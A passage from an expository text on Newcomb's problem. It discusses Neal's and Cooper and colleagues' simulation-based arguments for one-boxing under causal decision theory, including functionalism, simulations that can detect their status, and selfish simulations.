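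Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody ran a simulation. If behavior is what matters, something certain to match her choice may count as a copy of her. This would change the middle row to one box. The last row might have to change too. A gene test that is right 75% of the time gives the same probabilities as the coin and the simulation, and if the agent reasons as though she might be inside it, she takes one box there as well. Cooper and colleagues explicitly want CDT to recover the policy that looks best in advance by EDT's standard, so this is no objection to their mathematics. But someone who turned to the simulation argument to avoid EDT's advice about genes would have to hold that it applies only when a simulation is actually run.

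Their results also require that the prediction change continuously with the agent's policy. Nozick's original problem violates this condition because its predictor leaves the box empty if the agent chooses at random. The box contains the million if the agent takes only that box with probability 1, but it is empty if that probability is 0.999.

### Simulations that can tell what they are

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a process with the right organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of the agent is conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism may think the simulation has no experiences. She knows she has experiences, so for her q is zero. Neal says that such an agent should treat the prediction like a statistical one, which for him means taking both boxes. But the simulation goes through the same steps, including concluding "I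 am conscious, so I am the original", so it also takes both boxes, and the opaque box is empty.

A simulation might also notice some physical difference, as Andy could if he knew the colour of the real room. An agent who follows CDT would then take one box as the simulation and both as the original, and leave with $1,001,000. The predictor would be wrong about every such agent, so a good record with people who follow CDT and care about the original is evidence that its simulations can't tell what they are. The copy must have the same inputs as the original, and this also keeps the agent uncertain about which one it is.

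Exact matching might be impossible for human beings. Quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown state, and Neal thinks some people's choices depend on details too fine to measure. Exact matching would be easy for an AI in an artificial environment, since digital computers are built to allow copying. But Neal is unsure whether two identical runs would contain two conscious beings or one, which would make the value of q unclear too.

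### Selfish simulations

The calculation so far assumes that the simulation wants the original to be rich. The simulation will probably cease to exist once it has chosen, and will never spend the money. If the agent cares only about her own payoff, nothing she does as the simulation matters to her. Under CDT, she then considers only the case in which she is the original, so she takes both boxes. Under FDT, even a selfish agent takes one box, because if she is the original, the simulation's choice changes with hers.

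She doesn't need to care much for the other person. Suppose that, as the simulation, she values a dollar for the original at c dollars of her own. CDT then recommends one box if

q × c × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

If q is 1/2, c has to be above only 0.001, or a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

Neal doubts that complete indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared nothing for people who closely resemble her would have no reason to care about her own future self. Many people would reply that they will go on to have their future selves' experiences, and that a simulation has no such connection to its original. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal also offers a version that doesn't depend on this dispute. If the agent had always meant to give the money to charity, the original and the simulation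 want the same thing, and it doesn't matter which of them gives it.
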